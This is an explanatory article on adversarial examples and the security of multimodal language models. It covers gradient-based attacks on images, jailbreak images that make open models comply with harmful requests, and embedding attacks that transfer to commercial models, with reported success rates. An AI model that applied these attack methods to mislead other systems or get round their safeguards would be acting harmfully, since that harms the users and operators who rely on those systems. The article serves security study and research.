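# What Research on Adversarial Examples Teaches About the Security of Multimodal Language Models

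## Adversarial examples and how language models take in images, sound and video

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output or a specific output the attacker has chosen. The best-known examples are photographs that look unchanged to a person comparing them with the originals, but that an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list) labels absurdly, even though it labels the originals correctly. Researchers have studied such inputs for more than twenty years, at first on spam filters and malware detectors and later mostly on image classifiers. Multimodal language models, which accept images, audio or video as well as text, process pictures through networks closely related to those classifiers, so the older findings may apply to them too.

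### From spam filters to image networks

A typical spam filter of the early 2000s gave each word a positive weight if it appeared mostly in spam and a negative weight if it appeared mostly in legitimate mail. It blocked a message if the weights of its words added up to more than a threshold. A model that decides by a weighted sum is called linear. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between such a filter and a spammer who is penalised for each change to a message. The simulated spammer could add up to twenty words to a message. On a corpus with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed between 94 and 165 before the spammer added words, depending on the penalty for blocking legitimate mail, and all 481 afterwards. A filter designed to counter the spammer's best move reduced the misses to between 93 and 164, but this assumed that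 each side knew the other's penalties and methods.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic. Their attacker could only send test messages and watch which ones the filter blocked. Against linear filters trained on half a million Hotmail messages, more than half of the disguises their algorithm found needed no more than 17% more word changes than the minimum possible, though the search typically took thousands of test messages and sometimes hundreds of thousands. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they found that adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam through without any feedback from the filter, and that 30 words were enough when the spammer could send test messages. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained random words.

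Early results suggested that nonlinear models might resist evasion attacks. Biggio (2025), in a keynote titled *Wild Patterns*, recalls a 2013 study of malicious PDF files by Šrndić and Laskov, whose most aggressive evasion strategy worked half the time against a linear detector but on only 0.025% of files against a nonlinear one. Within a year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues had evaded nonlinear detectors too, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017). They used the gradient, which measures, for each feature of an input, how much the model's score would change if that feature changed slightly. Starting from a malicious PDF, they followed the gradient towards a "harmless" verdict, up to a maximum distance from the original file. They only added keywords, since removing them tends to break a PDF. Five to ten added keywords nearly always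 got a file past the linear detector, and the attack also worked on the nonlinear ones, though less quickly. Neural networks at first seemed much tougher because their score hardly changed around many malicious files, so the attack had almost no gradient to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack worked again.

The result that made the subject famous came from researchers who were trying to interpret deep image networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posted by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues in December 2013, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and a method for finding the smallest change to an image that makes a network give it a chosen label. The researchers found an adversarial example for every image they tried. In one set of pictures that the network AlexNet had labelled correctly, it labelled every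 altered copy "ostrich". The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but it was never right after adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, as people who worked on spam filtering already knew. Many readers had thought the problem was specific to deep networks.

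### An attack as an optimisation problem

Nearly all later work states the attack in one line. Take an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and a model with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from $y$; training pushes it down. The attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for a change $\delta$ that pushes it up:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)$$

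The condition under the "max" is the perturbation budget. It limits the change to each pixel, or each sample of a sound recording, to at most $\varepsilon$. A common choice for images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Other budgets limit the total size of the change or the number of pixels changed. All of these budgets are imperfect proxies for whether a person would notice the change.

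Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produces it, whereas Biggio and colleagues set a maximum size for the change and looked for the most confident mistake within that limit. Biggio and colleagues did this because an input that barely crosses the line between two classes stops working if the defender shifts the threshold slightly. A fixed limit also lets different laboratories test under the same conditions, which is probably why it became the usual choice.

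The standard method for solving the problem is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sgn" keeps only its sign, so that every pixel moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ back to the edge of that set. If a pixel starts at brightness 120 and may change by at most eight levels, it can range from 112 to 128, and a step that would take it to 129 leaves it at 128. The attack then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats.

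An attack that follows the gradient to increase the loss may not reach the highest point, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues therefore started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the peaks it reached were nearly all the same height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence comes from handwritten digits and thumbnail-sized photographs with ten possible labels, so it doesn't show whether the peaks of a language model's loss are also similar in height.

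### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

An attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The PDF experiment had a clear threat model, in which the attacker tries to get malware past a detector by adding up to a set number of keywords.

Goals divide into untargeted and targeted, or in the vocabulary of Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, error-generic and error-specific. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. A targeted attack has to produce one particular output, so the attacker lowers the loss for that output instead of raising the loss for the correct one. For a spam filter the two come to the same thing, because there is only one wrong answer to give about a spam message. For a language model they lie very far apart. It writes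 its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), assigning a probability to each possible next one, and the loss for a chosen text $y_1, y_2, \dots$ in reply to an image $x$ and a question $q$ is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x+\delta,\, q)$$

Lowering this number makes the model more likely to write exactly that text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) adds the objective of maximising the probability that the output contains forbidden content of some kind, whatever the wording. This is the objective of a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse, and it has no close counterpart among classifiers.

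Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can when a developer has published the model. The definition from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes knowledge of the training data, but projected gradient descent does not need that. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor gradients. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change, which NIST calls a score-based attack. If the system returns only a final verdict, as the filter did for Lowd and Meek's spammer, the attack is decision-based and usually needs more queries. Attacking a chat service that returns only text is closer to the decision-based case. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows a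 model's design but not its weights.

An attacker who can't access the target's gradients can also prepare the input on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and hope that it works on the target too. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on only 100 PDF files and evaded the real detectors almost as often as they did with full knowledge of them. This is called transfer, and it matters a great deal for the security of commercial language models.

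### One image on its way through a language model

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that is a good example because its parts are few and public. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents it as the minimal template for attaching vision to a language model.

When a user uploads a photograph and asks what is in it, the software first shrinks the picture to a fixed size, which is 336 by 336 pixels in LLaVA-1.5. A phone photograph has some twelve million pixels and the shrunken one about 113,000, so an alteration to the original file has to survive heavy averaging before any network receives the image.

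The small picture then goes to the encoder, the network that turns an image into vectors. LLaVA uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a matching caption have similar vectors. Such a vector is called an embedding. The encoder is a vision transformer. *Xmodel-VLM* (2024) describes how this kind of network cuts the image into patches of fixed size and converts each patch into a vector with a linear map. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a 336-by-336-pixel image gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. Many further layers combine information from different patches, and the encoder outputs 576 vectors, each describing one patch in the context of the whole image.

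These vectors have the wrong length and meaning for a language model, which takes word embeddings as input, so a projector converts them. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix $W$. The encoder $g$ computes $Z = g(x)$, and the projector computes $H = WZ$. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). The converted vectors join the words of the user's question in one sequence, which the language model processes to write its reply one token at a time.

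Other designs use more elaborate connections. Flamingo, for example, has extra layers inside the language model that look up image features as needed. But in these designs too, the input generally passes from an encoder through a connecting part to the language model.

Every step in this chain is differentiable, so an attacker can use the chain rule to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen sentence. Projected gradient descent therefore works on LLaVA much as it did on AlexNet. The method doesn't carry over directly to text, because a word is either in the prompt or not and can't be changed by a small amount. Ashwinee Panda, a researcher interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models*, says this is why finding the right words is harder than changing a few pixels.

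LLaVA's developers first trained the projector alone, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projector and the language model together. They kept the encoder frozen in both stages, so its weights are identical to those of the public CLIP encoder. Jain and colleagues argue that encoders reused in this way pass their existing weaknesses on to the new model.

### Sound, video and models trained on everything at once

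Language models take in audio in a similar way. A recording is a list of pressure values, commonly 16,000 a second for speech, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much any one of them can change. Most systems convert the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment, and cut it into short slices of time. An audio encoder, often taken from a speech recogniser, turns the slices into vectors, and a projector passes them to the language model.

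Multimodal models usually treat video as a sequence of still images. The software samples some frames, perhaps one a second, and runs each through an image encoder. At that rate, with 576 vectors a frame, a minute of video would fill 34,560 places in the language model's input. Many systems therefore merge neighbouring vectors to save room. Skipped frames don't affect the answer, even if an attacker has altered them.

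There is little research on sound and video. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video, but only four of those deal specifically with video. Nine involve audio.

Instead of using the encoder-and-projector design, developers of a growing number of models train one network on text, images and sometimes sound from the start. Some of these models still have an encoder, but developers train it together with the rest of the model, so there may be no public copy for an attacker to study. Others have no encoder and feed the patches almost directly into the main network. A third group turns an image into a series of codes from a fixed list, which the network treats like words. Choosing the nearest code is a kind of rounding, and gradients do not pass through rounding, so an attacker has to approximate that step. Results obtained on LLaVA may not apply to any of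 these models, though these differences do not show that they are safer. The developers of the largest commercial systems publish little about how their systems work.

### What might carry over

According to Biggio, work on classifiers had a clear mathematical formulation but studied toy problems and made little progress in twenty years. Work on language models has more realistic attacks but no agreed definition of a secure model. A picture of a cat has a correct label, but a question about a picture has many acceptable answers, and the same picture may come with a different question each time. The attacker often cannot see the model's weights and does not control how the file is processed before it reaches the model.

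The mathematics of adversarial attacks applies almost unchanged to multimodal language models, as do many of the components. NIST lists the resilience of multimodal models to evasion as an open problem. Researchers have learned much about how small a change is enough to fool a classifier, when an attack transfers, which defences fail and how to identify them. The question is which of these findings also hold for multimodal language models.

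## Why small changes to an input can control a model

Changing every pixel of a photograph by at most eight brightness levels can change an image classifier's answer, while random noise of the same size usually does not. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained the difference with an argument about sums in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called theirs the generally accepted explanation. Other explanations have appeared since, and they differ on whether larger models should be harder to fool.

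### Small effects that add up

If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to an image $x$, the score of a linear classifier with weights $w$ changes by $w \cdot \eta$. When each pixel value may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker can increase the score most by raising every value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowering every value with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. If the image has $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

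A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, because each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. Take $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.0314, and an average weight of 0.001:

$$0.0314 \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 4.7$$

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical total grows with the square root of $n$, which is about 388:

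$$0.0314 \times 0.001 \times 388 \approx 0.012$$

Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes. A shift of 4.7 toward the wrong class multiplies the odds of that class by about 110, so a classifier that assigned the right class a probability of 99% now assigns it about 47%. A shift of 0.012 leaves the probability at 99%.

Larger images are not necessarily easier to attack. A higher-resolution photograph of the same scene has more pixel values, but the score for the unaltered photograph would also grow with $n$, and training tends to produce smaller weights.

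Deep networks are nonlinear, but most of their parts behave almost linearly because that makes the networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore reasoned that one full-size step along the sign of the gradient should be enough to fool a network, and they called this the fast gradient sign method. When each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, the method raised the error of a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (People can still read digits after such a large change because the originals are almost purely black and white.) When the researchers moved a digit further in the same direction, the network's scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

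Later measurements fit the linear explanation less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the line from an image to its adversarial copy. A network of this kind is made of many linear pieces, and the line crossed many of them, typically more than a line in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because a path can cross many pieces and still be almost straight if their slopes are similar. Results collected in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) are harder to reconcile with the linear explanation. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the one-step attack caused error rates of 63% to 69% whether it could change each pixel by 2 brightness levels or 32. In a linear model, a change sixteen times as large would move the score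 sixteen times as far. The linear explanation is probably a good approximation close to the original image and a poor one further out, which would also explain why attackers recompute the gradient after every small step.

### Patterns that people do not use

The sum explains how small changes add up, but not what the weights respond to. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the weights often respond to real patterns in the data. Photographs contain faint regularities that predict the label but that people don't notice or need. Training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, so the network learns to use these regularities, and an attacker can overwrite them with a tiny change. Ilyas and colleagues called them non-robust features.

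The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used thumbnail photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, the researchers picked another class at random, altered the image slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. The researchers then trained a new network on them and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got about 63% right, where guessing would get 10%. Only the alterations connected the training photographs with their new labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also appear in real photographs of those classes.

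Some attacks apparently use patterns in the data, while others exploit quirks of one particular network. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples with a modified attack and found that a network trained on them learned almost nothing about real photographs.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition, an idea from research on the inner workings of networks, concerns how a network stores its features. A layer with $n$ numbers can hold at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are present in any one input, the network can give each its own direction and store many more than $n$ of them. The cost is interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write what the network reads for feature $j$ as

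$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activity, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. The sum on the right is the interference. Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.02. The interference is then 1.0, as much as if feature $j$ were fully present. Ordinary images would rarely raise a thousand features in such a coordinated way.

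This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, applied inside the network. It may also explain why the changes look like noise to a person, because they raise many features whose only connection to the target is that they overlap with it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Stevinson and colleagues removed superposition from one of their small networks by giving it as many dimensions as classes. In 1,000 attempts they found no adversarial example, because every change that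 altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

The evidence from real image networks is less direct because nobody can yet vary the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis compared ordinary versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with adversarially trained versions. They trained a second network to separate each version's activity into features. This worked better on the more robust versions, which suggests they had less superposition. Attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351.

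Stevinson and colleagues made image classifiers pass all their information through a narrow layer just before the final decision. They used the overlaps in the decision layer to predict how an attack aimed at one class would disturb the others. On photographs sorted into ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional limit was severe, cutting accuracy on unaltered images to 59%. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

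In an August 2026 follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi connects superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and found that adversarial training made them drop exactly the 70 weak ones. With fewer features to store, the networks had less superposition. The experiment's design made this result rather likely, because the attack's budget was several times the largest value a weak feature could take. The finding also raises a problem for Gorton and Lewis, because if adversarial training works by discarding fragile features, less superposition may be a side effect of robustness instead of its cause.

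### Do networks really mix unrelated concepts?

Many researchers came to believe in superposition because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread such cases. The cat and the car share a V-shaped contour, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately.

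Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar result by studying what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as it does features extracted by a separate network.

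How much Cammarata's percentages mean depends on what counts as one job. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still mix concepts. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary.

Even if the percentages hold up, they don't rule out superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. Something similar is unavoidable at the model's output. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 numbers, so the tokens' directions can't all be at right angles.

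The neuron studies also mostly concern strong activations on ordinary text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one language model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that weak activations hardly matter in normal use. But an attacker would try to make thousands of weak effects push the model in the same direction, which tests on ordinary text don't measure.

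*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions the assumption that a direction stands for a feature. Hewitt found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. If the meaning of a direction changes with the size of the vector, the interference formula describes only part of what happens.

A better test would be to attack the networks that Cammarata retrained. With some changes to InceptionV1's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. If these networks were as easy to fool as the original, then neurons that mix several features are probably not the main cause of adversarial examples. For now, superposition looks like one cause among several, with strong evidence in small networks but only indirect evidence in large ones.

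### What the explanations predict for larger models

According to the linear account, a model's vulnerability depends on how strongly its output responds to each pixel and how many pixels it accepts, so a larger language model is not safer just because it is larger. Developers still build these models from nearly linear parts, and many of the models now accept higher-resolution images than LLaVA did.

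If non-robust features are the cause, the weakness comes from the training data and from training only for accuracy. More data of the same kind would teach a model more of these features. A model with a public encoder would keep whichever of them the encoder already uses, however capable its language model is. Adversarial training should help because it makes these features useless, though it should also reduce accuracy somewhat.

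The superposition account leaves more room for robustness to improve with size. A wider network has more directions, so it needs less overlap to store the same features. But larger models also learn more features, and the account doesn't predict whether the number of features or directions grows faster. Widening the language model also wouldn't remove overlaps inside a small encoder.

None of the explanations yields a number for a particular model, so the only way to find out is to attack one.

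### Attacks on open multimodal models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, compared attacks through text with attacks through images. For text, they used brute force to find cases in which some wording was known to produce the forbidden output. The best text attacks of the time still failed to find such wording in most of these cases. However, by altering images with access to the models' weights, they were able to make LLaVA and other open multimodal models produce toxic text that the models normally avoided.

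The gap changed a month later, when Zou, Wang and colleagues published a much stronger text attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The earlier attacks had failed because they were weak, so their failure was little evidence that the models were safe.

As a harmless example of a white-box attack on an image, suppose a user shows PaliGemma 2, an open Google model, a red traffic light and asks whether to stop or go. One version of the model takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have the same 150,528 values as in the calculation above. The model's reply depends on whether "stop" or "go" gets the higher score as the next word. The attacker runs projected gradient descent on the gap between those two scores, changing the pixel values until "go" scores higher, though the light still looks red to a person.

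Newer models have the weakness too. A 2025 comparison ran untargeted attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision while the models answered questions about photographs. Both lost accuracy, but Llama 3.2 Vision lost less, especially when the attacks were allowed to make larger changes. That doesn't establish that it is more robust, because it was less accurate before the attacks and so had fewer correct answers to lose. The models also differ in their encoders, their training and the way they connect images to the language model, and comparing only two models can't show which of these differences affected the results.

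### Why pixels are easier to search than words

Researchers often explain why images give attackers so many options by counting the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ different 20-token suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a prompt. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values with 256 possible levels each, so there are roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images. Even if an attacker can change each value by at most eight levels, about $10^{970{,}000}$ remain.

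These counts don't show how easily an attacker can find an input that works. A document of 400,000 tokens also has about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions, but it is harder to optimise than an image. A model that ignored its image input would have just as many possible images, but none of them could affect it. The $10^{100}$ possible suffixes are already far more than anyone could try, yet Zou and colleagues found some that worked. An attacker only ever searches a minute part of either space, so success depends on how the attacker chooses what to try next.

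For an image, the gradient shows how to change all the pixels at once to strengthen the attack. A small step in that direction produces another valid image, and rounding to whole brightness levels changes little. For text, the gradient points from a word's embedding to a place where there is usually no word. The nearest real word may be some distance away and may even make the attack worse. Text attacks can use the gradient to find candidate replacements, but then have to test them, which takes far more computation for the same progress.

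An altered image can also give the language model inputs that text can't. A written prompt is limited to a fixed list of word embeddings, but the projector can turn an image into vectors that match no word. The encoder still limits which vectors an attacker can produce, but the range is much wider than the vocabulary allows. An attacker with white-box access can also adjust a sound recording in small, continuous steps, as with an image.

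### One change for many images

So far each change has belonged to a single image. A universal perturbation is one change that works when added to many different inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single $v$ that satisfies

$$\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x}\big[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big] \ge 1-\eta$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for image $x$ and $\eta$ is the share of images on which the change may fail. With a limit of ten brightness levels, they found changes that altered the labels of between 78% and 94% of new photographs, depending on the network.

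Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted something like this. In a linear model, the best change depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, but a single change can still work on many images if their gradients have enough in common.

This lets an attacker do the heavy computation only once, before knowing which image to alter. With a multimodal language model, the prompt can vary as well as the image. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023) optimised one image on a small set of harmful sentences and found that it made an open model comply with many harmful requests outside that set. Such an image can therefore work with many prompts on the model it was made for, but a study of about 40 open models found that image jailbreaks rarely worked on other models.

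## Changing what a model sees by moving an image's embedding

An embedding attack slightly changes one image so that an encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as a different image. A multimodal language model that relies on that encoder or a similar one then describes the second image, while a person still sees the first. These attacks worked on most of the commercial models researchers tested in 2026.

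### Matching a target instead of crossing a boundary

The attacker needs an encoder $g$, a source image $x$ to alter and a target image $x_t$ whose content the model should report. The problem is to find the change that brings the two embeddings closest together within the budget:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \| g(x+\delta) - g(x_t) \|$$

Many attacks maximise the cosine of the angle between the embeddings instead, which is equivalent when all embeddings have length one. Projected gradient descent works for both versions. The calculation doesn't involve a language model, and the attacker doesn't need to know what a user will ask about the picture.

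An attack on a classifier can stop as soon as the wrong label scores slightly higher than the right one, even though the network's internal representation of the altered image may still be closer to the original's than to any other image's. An embedding attack has to move the image's embedding to a particular point, which means matching several hundred numbers at once. This is harder but more useful to an attacker, because a system that computes captions, answers and search results from the embedding will get all of them wrong in the same way, including answers to questions the attacker never anticipated.

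CLIP compares a picture with captions through a single summary vector, but a language model like LLaVA receives a separate vector for each patch of the picture. An altered image can therefore match the target's summary vector while its patch vectors still differ from the target's. Much of the progress in these attacks since 2023 has come from matching more than the summary vector.

### From hidden layers to shared embeddings

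Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They altered a photograph until its representation in a network's inner layers closely resembled that of a chosen photograph from another class, whereas earlier attacks on image classifiers had targeted the label. The changes were too small for a person to notice. The altered photographs' representations also looked like those of ordinary images, so a defender would have had trouble spotting them as outliers.

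Attacks that moved an image's embedding were limited at first because each classifier had its own inner layers. After OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, developers reused its embeddings for search, labelling, image generation and language models, so one altered image could mislead many systems built on the same encoder. Captions have CLIP embeddings too, so an attacker could also move an image's embedding toward that of a chosen sentence.

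Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2024) took this furthest in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*. They worked with encoders such as Meta's ImageBind, which embeds images, text and sound in one shared space. They altered images and sounds so that their embeddings were close to that of a chosen input of another kind, such as an unrelated sentence for a picture. The altered inputs misled image generation, text generation, classification and audio retrieval, although the researchers had not designed them for any particular task. A version of the attack also worked on Amazon's commercial embedding model Titan, whose weights the researchers did not have.

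Zhao, Pang and colleagues had already applied the attack to language models in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They used CLIP and BLIP, another open model, to make images that led LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and other open models to write descriptions close to a chosen sentence. They tried targeting the embedding of the sentence itself and the embedding of a picture generated from the sentence. Attacks that targeted the picture transferred better, probably because image embeddings lie closer to each other than to text embeddings, even in a shared space. Most later attacks use a target picture.

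### How little has to change

A simplified encoder shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose a matrix $A$ turns the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image into an embedding of 768 numbers. All embeddings have length one, and those of the source and the target are 1.2 apart. (Two vectors of length one can be at most 2 apart, and a distance of 1.2 means a cosine similarity of 0.28, so the encoder treats the pictures as quite different.) The matrix responds to 768 directions in the space of images, scales any change along them by 0.5, and ignores the other 149,760. The shortest change that moves the embedding all the way to the target then has length

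$$\|\delta\| = \frac{1.2}{0.5} = 2.4$$

and if the attacker spreads it evenly over the image, each value changes by

$$\frac{2.4}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx \frac{2.4}{388} \approx 0.0062 \approx \frac{1.6}{255}$$

That is less than two brightness levels, though in practice some values would have to change more than others. A change of eight levels in every value would have length 12.2, about five times the length needed for the attack.

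The two photographs themselves are much further apart. If their values typically differ by 0.3, the difference between them has length 116. Nearly all of that difference lies in directions that don't affect the embedding. The attacker copies only the small part that does, so the altered picture doesn't come to look like the target. Random noise of length 2.4 would also lie mostly in directions that have no effect, so it would move the embedding by only about 0.09, and hardly at all towards the target.

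If the scaling factor were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the change would have to be five times as large, or about 8/255 per value. The calculation also assumes that the encoder is linear, which real encoders are not, and that the attacker has the encoder. An attacker who doesn't have it needs a much larger change.

### Attacks on commercial models

Recent attacks on Claude, Gemini and GPT use open encoders as surrogates and rely on a kind of transfer that image jailbreaks rarely achieve.

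*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presented one such attack, M-Attack. At each step, it compares a random crop of the altered picture with the target, which discourages changes that depend on one exact framing. FOA-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), also matches groups of patches.

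Nie, Zhang and colleagues introduced O-Attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026). Earlier attacks had matched only CLIP's final embedding. The researchers ran 1,000 captioned photographs through several models and compared how each layer arranged them. Some earlier layers matched the text encoder's arrangement at least as closely as the final layer did, and some were also more similar than the final layer to layers in the encoder of another model, InternVL 3.5. O-Attack therefore matches a range of late layers. It also varies the surrogates at random as it runs and favours changes that succeed about equally on all of them. The attack also uses captions, and without them its average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 64.2%.

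For the main test, Nie and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 random target photographs. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16/255, twice the common limit. They used only three open CLIP models as surrogates and sent nothing to the commercial models until the images were finished. They then asked each commercial model to describe the altered image and the target image. Another language model, which they do not name, scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

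O-Attack succeeded in 77.1% of attempts on average across ten commercial models. With the same surrogates, M-Attack averaged 36.2% and FOA-Attack 44.0%. The best earlier attack, a revised M-Attack with one more surrogate, averaged 65.5%. O-Attack's success rate was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1, and was lowest on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, at 62.3%. Preparing one image took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

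Nie and colleagues describe all ten models as frontier models, but some are smaller members of their families. The Claude model was Sonnet 4.6 and the Gemini model was 3.1 Flash-Lite. It is unclear which version of Grok they tested, because the main results list Grok 4.3 and the appendix lists Grok 4.1 Fast.

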